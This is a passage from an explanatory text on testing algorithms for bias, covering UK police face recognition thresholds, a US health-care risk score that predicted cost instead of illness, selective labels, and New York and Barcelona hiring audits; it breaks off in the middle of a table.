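Pymetrics' auditors and Meta's reviewer could compare outcomes between groups but not errors, because they had no known right answers to check against. In face recognition, a tester who takes the photographs knows whose face each one shows and can count the mistakes. In the best-known early test of this kind, *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament through programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender. The programs got at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within months, and when Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested them, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Programs from Amazon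 and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, got 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women wrong, so publishing the results seems to have put pressure mainly on the companies named.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests how well algorithms recognise people, which is a different task from guessing their gender. In 2019 it examined 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. When these searched for one face among many, African American women were more likely than other groups to receive a false positive, according to ID Tech Wire. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that NIST's latest results still contain demographic disparities for one-to-one comparison, which checks whether two photographs show the same person.

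### How a search works

UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. A search starts with a *probe image* of an unknown person, such as a still from a security or doorbell camera. An algorithm from the company Cognitec compares this image with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone. The algorithm gives each photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any convincing match to the investigating officer, who reviews it again and is supposed to look for other evidence.

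A *false positive identification* occurs when the person in the probe image has no photograph in the database but the search returns somebody anyway. This can harm the person whose custody photograph is returned. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that many of these people have never been charged.

Police can't tell from their own searches how often such mistakes happen, because they don't know which of the unknown people are missing from the database. The Home Office therefore commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

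### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. Some photographs were custody-style portraits, and others were selfies or ordinary pictures taken indoors and outdoors. The laboratory added the portraits to nearly 180,000 real custody photographs, about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

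It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait it had taken out. In the second set, anyone the algorithm returned was a false positive. With no threshold, the right volunteer came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so there was almost no room for a gap between groups. But without a threshold, every search for an absent person also returns strangers. These are the results at five thresholds:

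| Threshold | Correct person returned | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

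Groups here are based on the person in the probe image. The strangers the search returns usually belong to the same group as that person, so the burden on them follows roughly the same pattern across groups.

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black people was 5.5%, but this averages 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The results by sex alone are also misleading. Women had a rate of 3.8% and men 1.5%, but without Black women the women's rate would have been no higher than the men's. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, though chance could explain the difference. A tester who looked at ethnicity and sex separately would have understated the problem for Black women and wrongly found one for Black men. The rate also varied by age, from 0.1% for people aged 42 and over to between 2% and 5% for the younger groups.

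Press coverage has focused on Black and white women, whose error rates at this threshold differ by a factor of almost 100. That ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the rate for white women is as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if a single volunteer had produced all the errors in that group. The ratio also changes with the threshold. It falls to about 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.7, while the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 35 and then 57. The rate for Black women is more certain. Its standard error is 2.6 points, so the true rate for similar photographs probably lies between 5% and 15%.

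That margin is wide because the test included only 60 Black women. Each appeared in about ten searches, but the standard error is twice what 600 unrelated searches would give, which suggests that the errors cluster on particular faces. Recruiting more people would therefore help more than photographing the same people again. The published results also don't break down errors by age, ethnicity and sex together. Young Black women may well have the highest error rate, but dividing 60 women among four age bands would leave only about 15 in each. There were only 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity, and no separate results were published for them.

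### Why the police database will give different rates

The volunteers' photographs were sharp and showed the whole face, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, but security cameras often produce much worse images. The laboratory warns that image quality can shift the similarity scores, so a threshold that works on its photographs may not suit those from real police use. The photographs being searched can also be poor. In Scotland, a "sizeable portion" of custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face matching, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

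The database also differs in size and composition. The laboratory gave each group equal numbers, which is the right way to compare how well the algorithm handles different faces. In the arrest figures it quotes, however, Black women account for 1% of arrests and white women for 13%. If custody photographs follow those proportions, the police database holds about 6 times as many photographs of Black women as the test did, and 84 times as many of white women. Suppose that false matches come only from the person's own group and that every photograph adds the same independent chance of one. A rate *r* in the test then becomes, in a database *k* times as large,

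$$r' = 1-(1-r)^k$$

At a threshold of 0.8, this gives about 49% for Black women and 8% for white women. Both figures are rough, and probably too high because errors cluster. Even so, false positives appear to be far more common in real searches than in the laboratory, and the ratio between the two groups' rates appears to be closer to six than to a hundred.

Each group's share of the false matches also depends on who the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the strangers returned as the top match. Their share fell to 9% when the laboratory reweighted the searches to match each group's share of arrests. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. That is a fair reading of the totals, but 9% is still about nine times Black women's share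 of the reweighted searches.

### What a higher threshold buys

The algorithm occasionally gives two strangers a high similarity score, and this happens more often when both are Black women. Raising the threshold doesn't make it better at telling Black women apart. At a threshold of 0.9, no pair of strangers in the test scored high enough to count as a match, so every group's false match rate was zero. As the threshold falls, the highest-scoring pairs are the first to count as matches, and many of those are pairs of Black women.

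Raising the match threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cuts the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, but the algorithm then misses another 16 people in every 1,000 searches for someone who is in the database. Raising it again to 0.9 misses 55 more per 1,000 and opens a gap in how often the algorithm finds people from each group. It then finds 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, with Black men lowest at 83%. Police also use the system to identify missing and dead people, so a missed match can hurt their families.

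On the laboratory's photographs, a threshold of 0.85 appears to offer a good trade-off. The police tried a higher threshold in real searches and abandoned it within weeks.

### Raised in September, lowered in October

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered an increase in the threshold but reversed it the following month. Wilding and Boffey revealed this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, drawing on the council's documents. In them, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but said it had badly damaged operational effectiveness. The share of searches returning a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

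This drop is far larger than the laboratory's figures for missed matches suggest. Most of the lost results may have shown the wrong person, in which case police lost little of value, or blurred images may give even correct matches low scores, which would mean police lost real leads. Police could find out by counting how many past matches later confirmed by other evidence would still score above the higher threshold.

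The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* weakly supports the first explanation. Only 81 of 4,006 searches in Scotland (2%) led to a positive match. The searches covered a second database as well as the national one, and the review doesn't separate people who weren't in the databases from people the algorithm missed. Still, if positive matches are similarly rare in the rest of the UK, most of the searches in that 56% produced no useful lead.

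The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says that at the police's setting, the algorithm finds the person in over 99% of searches for someone who is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women is about 10% or higher. The Home Office described this finding as a greater likelihood of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

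It defends the system by pointing to human checks. Search results count as intelligence, not evidence, a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine every possible match, and no decision depends on the algorithm alone. After the test, the police reissued their guidance to remind operators of these checks. The argument has some force, because an officer can reject a wrong face but can't recover a right one that the search missed. However, the laboratory's test left out the human checks, so it doesn't show how many false matches they remove or whether they work equally well for every group. The checks are also hard, because the candidates are the faces most similar to the searched one among 19 million.

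By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from one of these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

### Was the gap avoidable?

The police had at least two alternatives to accepting the gap or losing leads, one of which was to update their software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that they were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and that Cognitec says later versions greatly reduced the bias. Cognitec is describing its own product, but a test on the laboratory's existing photographs could have checked the claim.

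The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used an algorithm from another company, NEC. Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that the laboratory had tested this algorithm in an earlier study and found no variation between groups in this type of search. That would be strong evidence that police can run these searches without the disparity, if the study counted false positives at a working threshold. The threshold matters because, without one, Cognitec's algorithm also finds people almost equally well in every group.

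The public learned of the results in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs were briefed in September 2024. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had heard only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men and differences between ethnic groups, as Wilding and Boffey also reported.

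### A new algorithm and a promised law

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory has also tested. In December 2025 the Home Office said that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation" and that police would try it early in 2026. By November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it described the algorithm as "without bias" and promised it to forces from 2027.

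The earlier wording is more accurate. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist, particularly in a test with 60 people in a group. The old algorithm also had settings with no significant difference in false positives, and the police abandoned a higher setting because it produced too few leads. A more accurate algorithm should make that choice easier, but its fairness in use will still depend on the threshold the police choose.

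The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the system. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectors' findings, published in November 2026. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied on a possible match without making enough other checks, which weakens the Home Office's main defence. Even if officers are equally careless with everyone, the harm will be unequal, because the algorithm produces more false matches for some groups. Forces also did not always record their use of the system. Without those records, nobody can calculate how often possible matches are wrong for each group and so test whether the human checks work.

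Earlier the same month, the government announced a law to govern police face recognition. Police technologies will have to be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race, and a new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. In 2024 the police had an independent test and still went back to the setting they preferred, so a duty to test would not by itself have changed what happened. A watchdog that saw the results and could object to the threshold might have changed it. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. When the commissioner wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

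## A US health-care risk score: predicting the wrong outcome

Few developers have an answer key like the one used to test police face recognition. They usually test a model against the same label it learned to predict, so the test repeats any error in that label.

The best-known case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a commercial score that US health systems and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Health systems assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the extra help, so they want to predict future need.

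### Why the score predicted cost

The score used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Cost was a reasonable choice because insurers already record it, sicker people usually cost more, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted costs.

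But cost measures the care people receive, which can fall well short of the care they need. Someone who can't get time off work, lives far from a clinic or distrusts doctors will cost less than an equally ill person who sees a specialist every month. All the patients in the study had insurance, yet Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the spending on their care went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

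If each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year in one group and $1,600 in another, a patient correctly predicted to cost $8,000 has four illnesses in the first group and five in the second. A more accurate model of cost would not remove this difference. Adding inputs could even make it worse, since an input such as distance to a specialist may help predict cost but do little to predict illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits this case and examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a score identifies.

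### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
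| Next year's cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients.

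The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many places were at stake. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score is unlikely to achieve that, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not be available in advance. The simulation also swapped patients in only one direction.

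A second experiment is a better guide to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three models in the same way on different labels and compared the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
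| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting avoidable costs instead of total costs raised the Black share by half and also captured more of the spending that a care programme might prevent. This is strong evidence that the disparity was unjustified, because even a hospital that cared only about saving money could have used a better label.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and the training process stayed the same. The 84% may slightly overstate the improvement, because a score trained partly on health should do well on a test that counts illnesses.

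### The checks it would have passed

Leaving race out of the inputs had not helped, and the other usual checks would have done no better.

An audit of selection rates would have wrongly suggested that the score disadvantaged white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be chosen. The impact ratio for white patients was therefore 0.63. Black patients were chosen more often because they were sicker, but given how much sicker they were, they should have been chosen far more often still.

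Subgroup testing against actual costs would have found the predictions about equally reliable for Black and white patients. The paper doesn't report error rates for high-cost patients. But Black patients had higher costs on average and were more likely to get top scores, so the score probably flagged high-cost Black patients at least as often as high-cost white patients.

Training the model with a fairness constraint based on the same label could have done harm. Requiring equal selection rates would have cut the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 11.9%. Requiring the model to catch high-cost patients equally often in each group would probably have changed little, or moved some places to white patients. Reweighting has the same weakness, as in Amsterdam, where the city admitted its label was subjective.

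Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each band of scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

### A second measure of need

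The researchers found the problem because the hospital's records let them compare the score with the same patients' diagnoses, test results and vital signs, not just their costs. They also knew the score's inputs and what it predicted, which outsiders rarely do. The manufacturer reproduced the result on data it already held, so it could have found the problem itself, though not by testing the score against cost alone.

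The second measure relies on doctors' diagnoses, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9. If more of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the records show.

### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Missing diagnoses are one example of *selective labels*, outcomes recorded only for people selected by an earlier decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of bail and lending, where a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds the same problem in research on child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

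Suppose a bank tests a new lending model on two groups of applicants, A and B, each with 800 people who would repay a loan. The bank's loan officers used to be stricter with group B.

| People who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the past, so the bank knows they repaid | 700 | 400 |
| Of these, approved by the new model | 630 (90%) | 360 (90%) |
| Rejected in the past, so the bank doesn't know | 100 | 400 |
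| Of these, approved by the new model | 10 (10%) | 120 (30%) |
| All approved by the new model | 640 of 800 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |

The bank can see only the first two rows. In its test, the model approves 90% of good borrowers in both groups, but the true figures are 80% for A and 60% for B. Half of B's good borrowers are missing from the test, and the new model turns most of them down. Real evaluations have the same weakness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research showing that testing a lending model only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

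Lenders often use "reject inference", which estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), most methods for training fair models made no such adjustment. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparity only among accepted people, and uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes. But such estimates have to be learned from accepted people, so they can be wrong if loan officers acted on something the records omit, such as how an applicant came across in an interview.

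A bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject and see who repays, though some of those loans would go bad. Amsterdam's proposed random welfare checks would collect outcomes in a similar way. An audit of selection rates would not need these outcomes, but the health score shows how misleading selection rates can be.

### When the labels are right and the results still differ

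Even when everyone's labels are correct, error rates may differ between groups because their real risks differ, as in the housing benefit example. Equal error rates may also hide a worse model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* by working out how the best possible model would behave under different causal assumptions.

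One of their cases is *label shift*. In medical terms, an illness produces the same signs in everyone but is more common in one group. In their simulation, half of one group and a tenth of the other have the condition. Each person has a single measurement, which averages 1 in people with the condition and −1 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1. If a model flags everyone whose predicted chance of illness is at least 50%, these settings imply the following results for the best model that ignores group membership and the best one that uses it:

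| | Group A (50% ill) | Group B (10% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores group:** ill people flagged | 72% | 72% |
| Healthy people flagged | 8% | 8% |
| Flags that are correct | 90% | 51% |
| **Uses group:** ill people flagged | 84% | 46% |
| Healthy people flagged | 16% | 2% |
| Flags that are correct | 84% | 74% |

The first model has equal error rates, but when it gives someone a 50% chance of illness, the actual chance is 70% in group A and 21% in group B. It also makes 180 mistakes per 1,000 people in group A, compared with the second model's 159, and 98 in group B, compared with 70. A hospital that insisted on equal error rates would choose the first model and miss an additional 62 ill people per 1,000 in group A, the group with more illness.

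The second model finds only 46% of ill people in group B. The measurement is equally informative in both groups, but when an illness is rare, a result must be more extreme before illness becomes the more likely explanation. If missing an ill person is worse than a false alarm, the hospital should lower the 50% threshold for everyone.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing ordinary subgroup results with comparisons that adjust for differences between groups, such as how common an illness is. The first model is right for 82% of people in A and 90% in B. If an evaluator weights B's ill members to count for half of the group, B's figure falls to 82%, so the difference in how common the illness is explains the whole gap in accuracy.

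A model that flagged people at random would also pass a check that uses this adjustment, so passing doesn't show that a model works well. The evaluator must also decide what to adjust for, which requires a view of why the groups differ. The data alone generally can't establish why, so Kusner and Loftus recommend also using experiments and expert knowledge (*Nature*, 2020, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*).

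They also point out that an accurate label can reflect discrimination. If employers discriminate against disabled people, some of those people will be less able to repay a loan. A lender can then approve the same share of disabled and non-disabled applicants who would repay, but this test leaves out the disabled people who would have been able to repay if employers had not discriminated against them.

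### US rules since the study

Obermeyer and colleagues began an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to build a better score, and hoped that other companies would follow. For a time, starting in January 2025, federal rules also required certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included the tool's intended use, its training data, and how its developer had validated it. A hospital might have noticed from them that a tool for finding patients with complex needs had been validated against cost, although its performance figures would have looked good.

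The government withdrew this requirement in October 2026, when it finalised a deregulatory rule that eliminates these AI "model cards", as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. When it proposed the rule, the responsible agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

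Civil rights enforcement has narrowed too. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (HHS, 2026). The regulations had covered discriminatory effects as well as intent, and the change took effect immediately, without a public comment period (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). The health score did not use race, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone meant to disadvantage Black patients, so a case against a similar score would now be much harder to bring under these regulations, though other laws may still apply.

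## Hiring audits in New York and Barcelona

While US federal agencies were withdrawing rules on biased algorithms, New York City kept a law that makes employers publish bias audits of their hiring software. Each audit covers a tool but not the decisions people make around it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined the whole hiring process at a public employment agency in Barcelona, including the work of its staff, and found gaps between women and men that the hiring totals did not reveal.

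### What New York requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

The definition leaves out a lot of software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool can qualify: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer that bases half of each decision on a vendor's score and the rest on an interview and a CV therefore needs an audit, while one that buys the same score but gives the interview more weight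 normally doesn't. Software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply is also exempt, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), because the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The pymetrics auditors had agreed to leave such combinations out. The ratios do not cover age or disability, and the auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If a tool gives scores instead of passing or rejecting people, the auditor replaces selection rates with *scoring rates*, the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

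Few employers interview everyone above the median, and the impact ratio depends on the cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a test, and 550 men and 450 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.82. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the top 200 will include about 122 men and 78 women. An employer that interviews only those 200 has an impact ratio of 0.64 but publishes an audit with a ratio of 0.82.

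An employer that contributed some of its own data, or is using the tool for the first time, may rely on an audit that pools several employers' data. New York sets no minimum contribution and doesn't require the jobs to be similar, so a low ratio at one employer may not show up in the pooled results, as happened with pymetrics. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use "test data", and the city has set no requirements for it.

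Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using a tool, whatever the audit finds. It requires only the audit, the published summary and the notice, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers (5%) had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

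The 5% is not a compliance rate, because an employer without a report may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Galdón-Clavell overlooks this when citing the study and describes all 391 employers as covered by the law.

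Nearly all the published results were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios.

Employers have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. So the published audits probably make the city's hiring tools look fairer than they are.

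### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find for *Auditing the Audits*. By November 2024 they had 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Much of the difference between that figure and the nine ratios in 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has a 2% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one will be is about one in three. The larger sample probably also contained more low ratios. All of them involved race or a combination of race and sex, so an audit limited to sex would have found none of them.

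Missing information makes even the favourable ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in the range

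$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 known Black applicants (45%) and 50% of the most selected group, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all 100 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants would be 90/300, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

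With these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The figure is 28% if the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones. The city doesn't let auditors estimate race from other information, which Meta does for its housing ads. But Gerchick and colleagues recommend a simple improvement, publishing the selection rate of the unknown applicants. If the tool in the example selected 45 of the 100, at most 55 rejected applicants could be Black. Black applicants' lowest possible selection rate would then be 90/255, or 35%, and the ratio would be at least 0.71 if the top group's rate stayed at 50%.

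About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which makes the audit worthless because random scores come out roughly equal for every group however biased the real tool is. In another report, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

Pooling also makes the audits hard to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include results from the same analyses. A reader can't tell how much of the data came from any one company. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job the tool was used for. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's formula because it divides by the highest rate.

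A careful auditor could avoid many of these problems, but the law doesn't require that auditors get the access they would need. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law leaves auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from a vendor, so neither the employer nor its auditor can usually inspect the model or its training data.

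### Weak enforcement, and some signs of change

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This was unlikely to work well, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, according to DLA Piper. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the department. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department had made little use of the city technology office meant to help it decide which tools the law covers.

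The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more capacity to act on them. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data-analysis division, and tells companies to expect tougher enforcement under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026. Levine has stressed enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But his early priorities also include subscription traps and personalised pricing, so a fine for a missing bias audit would be better evidence that he is prioritising hiring tools.

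Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, which New York City's audit law doesn't do. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not audits, although courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when judging a discrimination claim.

### The case for the law

Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives two examples of why people wanted hiring software checked. A tutoring company settled a federal case over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German scored 6 out of 9 for English.

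Both are good reasons to test hiring software, but not good reasons to use this particular test. The required calculations leave out age, and a tool that can't distinguish German from English could still pass every group at the same rate.

A better argument is that the law makes employers examine the hiring tools they have bought. Wright and colleagues criticise the law, but think it is most likely to help by forcing employers to measure outcomes, discuss them and ask whether they need the tool. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found some employers avoiding these tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this benefits applicants, because the people who replace the software may be more biased, and no law requires an audit of them.

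The law also produced the 116 audits, which are flawed but let outsiders compare vendors and see which parts of the rules failed. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents the law as an example of what cities do when there is no comprehensive national legislation. Later laws could keep the audit requirement and fix the most obvious faults. They could define coverage by what a tool does rather than by how much weight an employer says it gives the score, and they could require employers to file their audits in a public register.

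### Seven stages in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send shortlists to employers. Galdón-Clavell obtained about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy, and mapped the process in seven stages:

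| Stage | What happens | What the auditor could not see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Whether anyone checked it for unfair requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns an analyst | How analysts' decisions compare |
| 3 | The analyst chooses search terms | Which terms the analyst used |
| 4 | TalentClue searches its profiles | How it matches and ranks people, and which filters the analyst used |
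| 5 | TalentClue returns some profiles | Who was left out |
| 6 | The analyst makes a shortlist | Why the analyst chose or rejected someone |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | How the employer decided, and many of the outcomes |

The fourth stage is particularly worrying because TalentClue's filters include sex and age. An analyst could exclude every woman from a search, and the agency would have no record of it. The agency also doesn't know how TalentClue ranks candidates or whether the vendor has tested the ranking for bias.

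### Equal hires and unequal shortlists

Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. That gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. But shortlisting rates differed by the type of job:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
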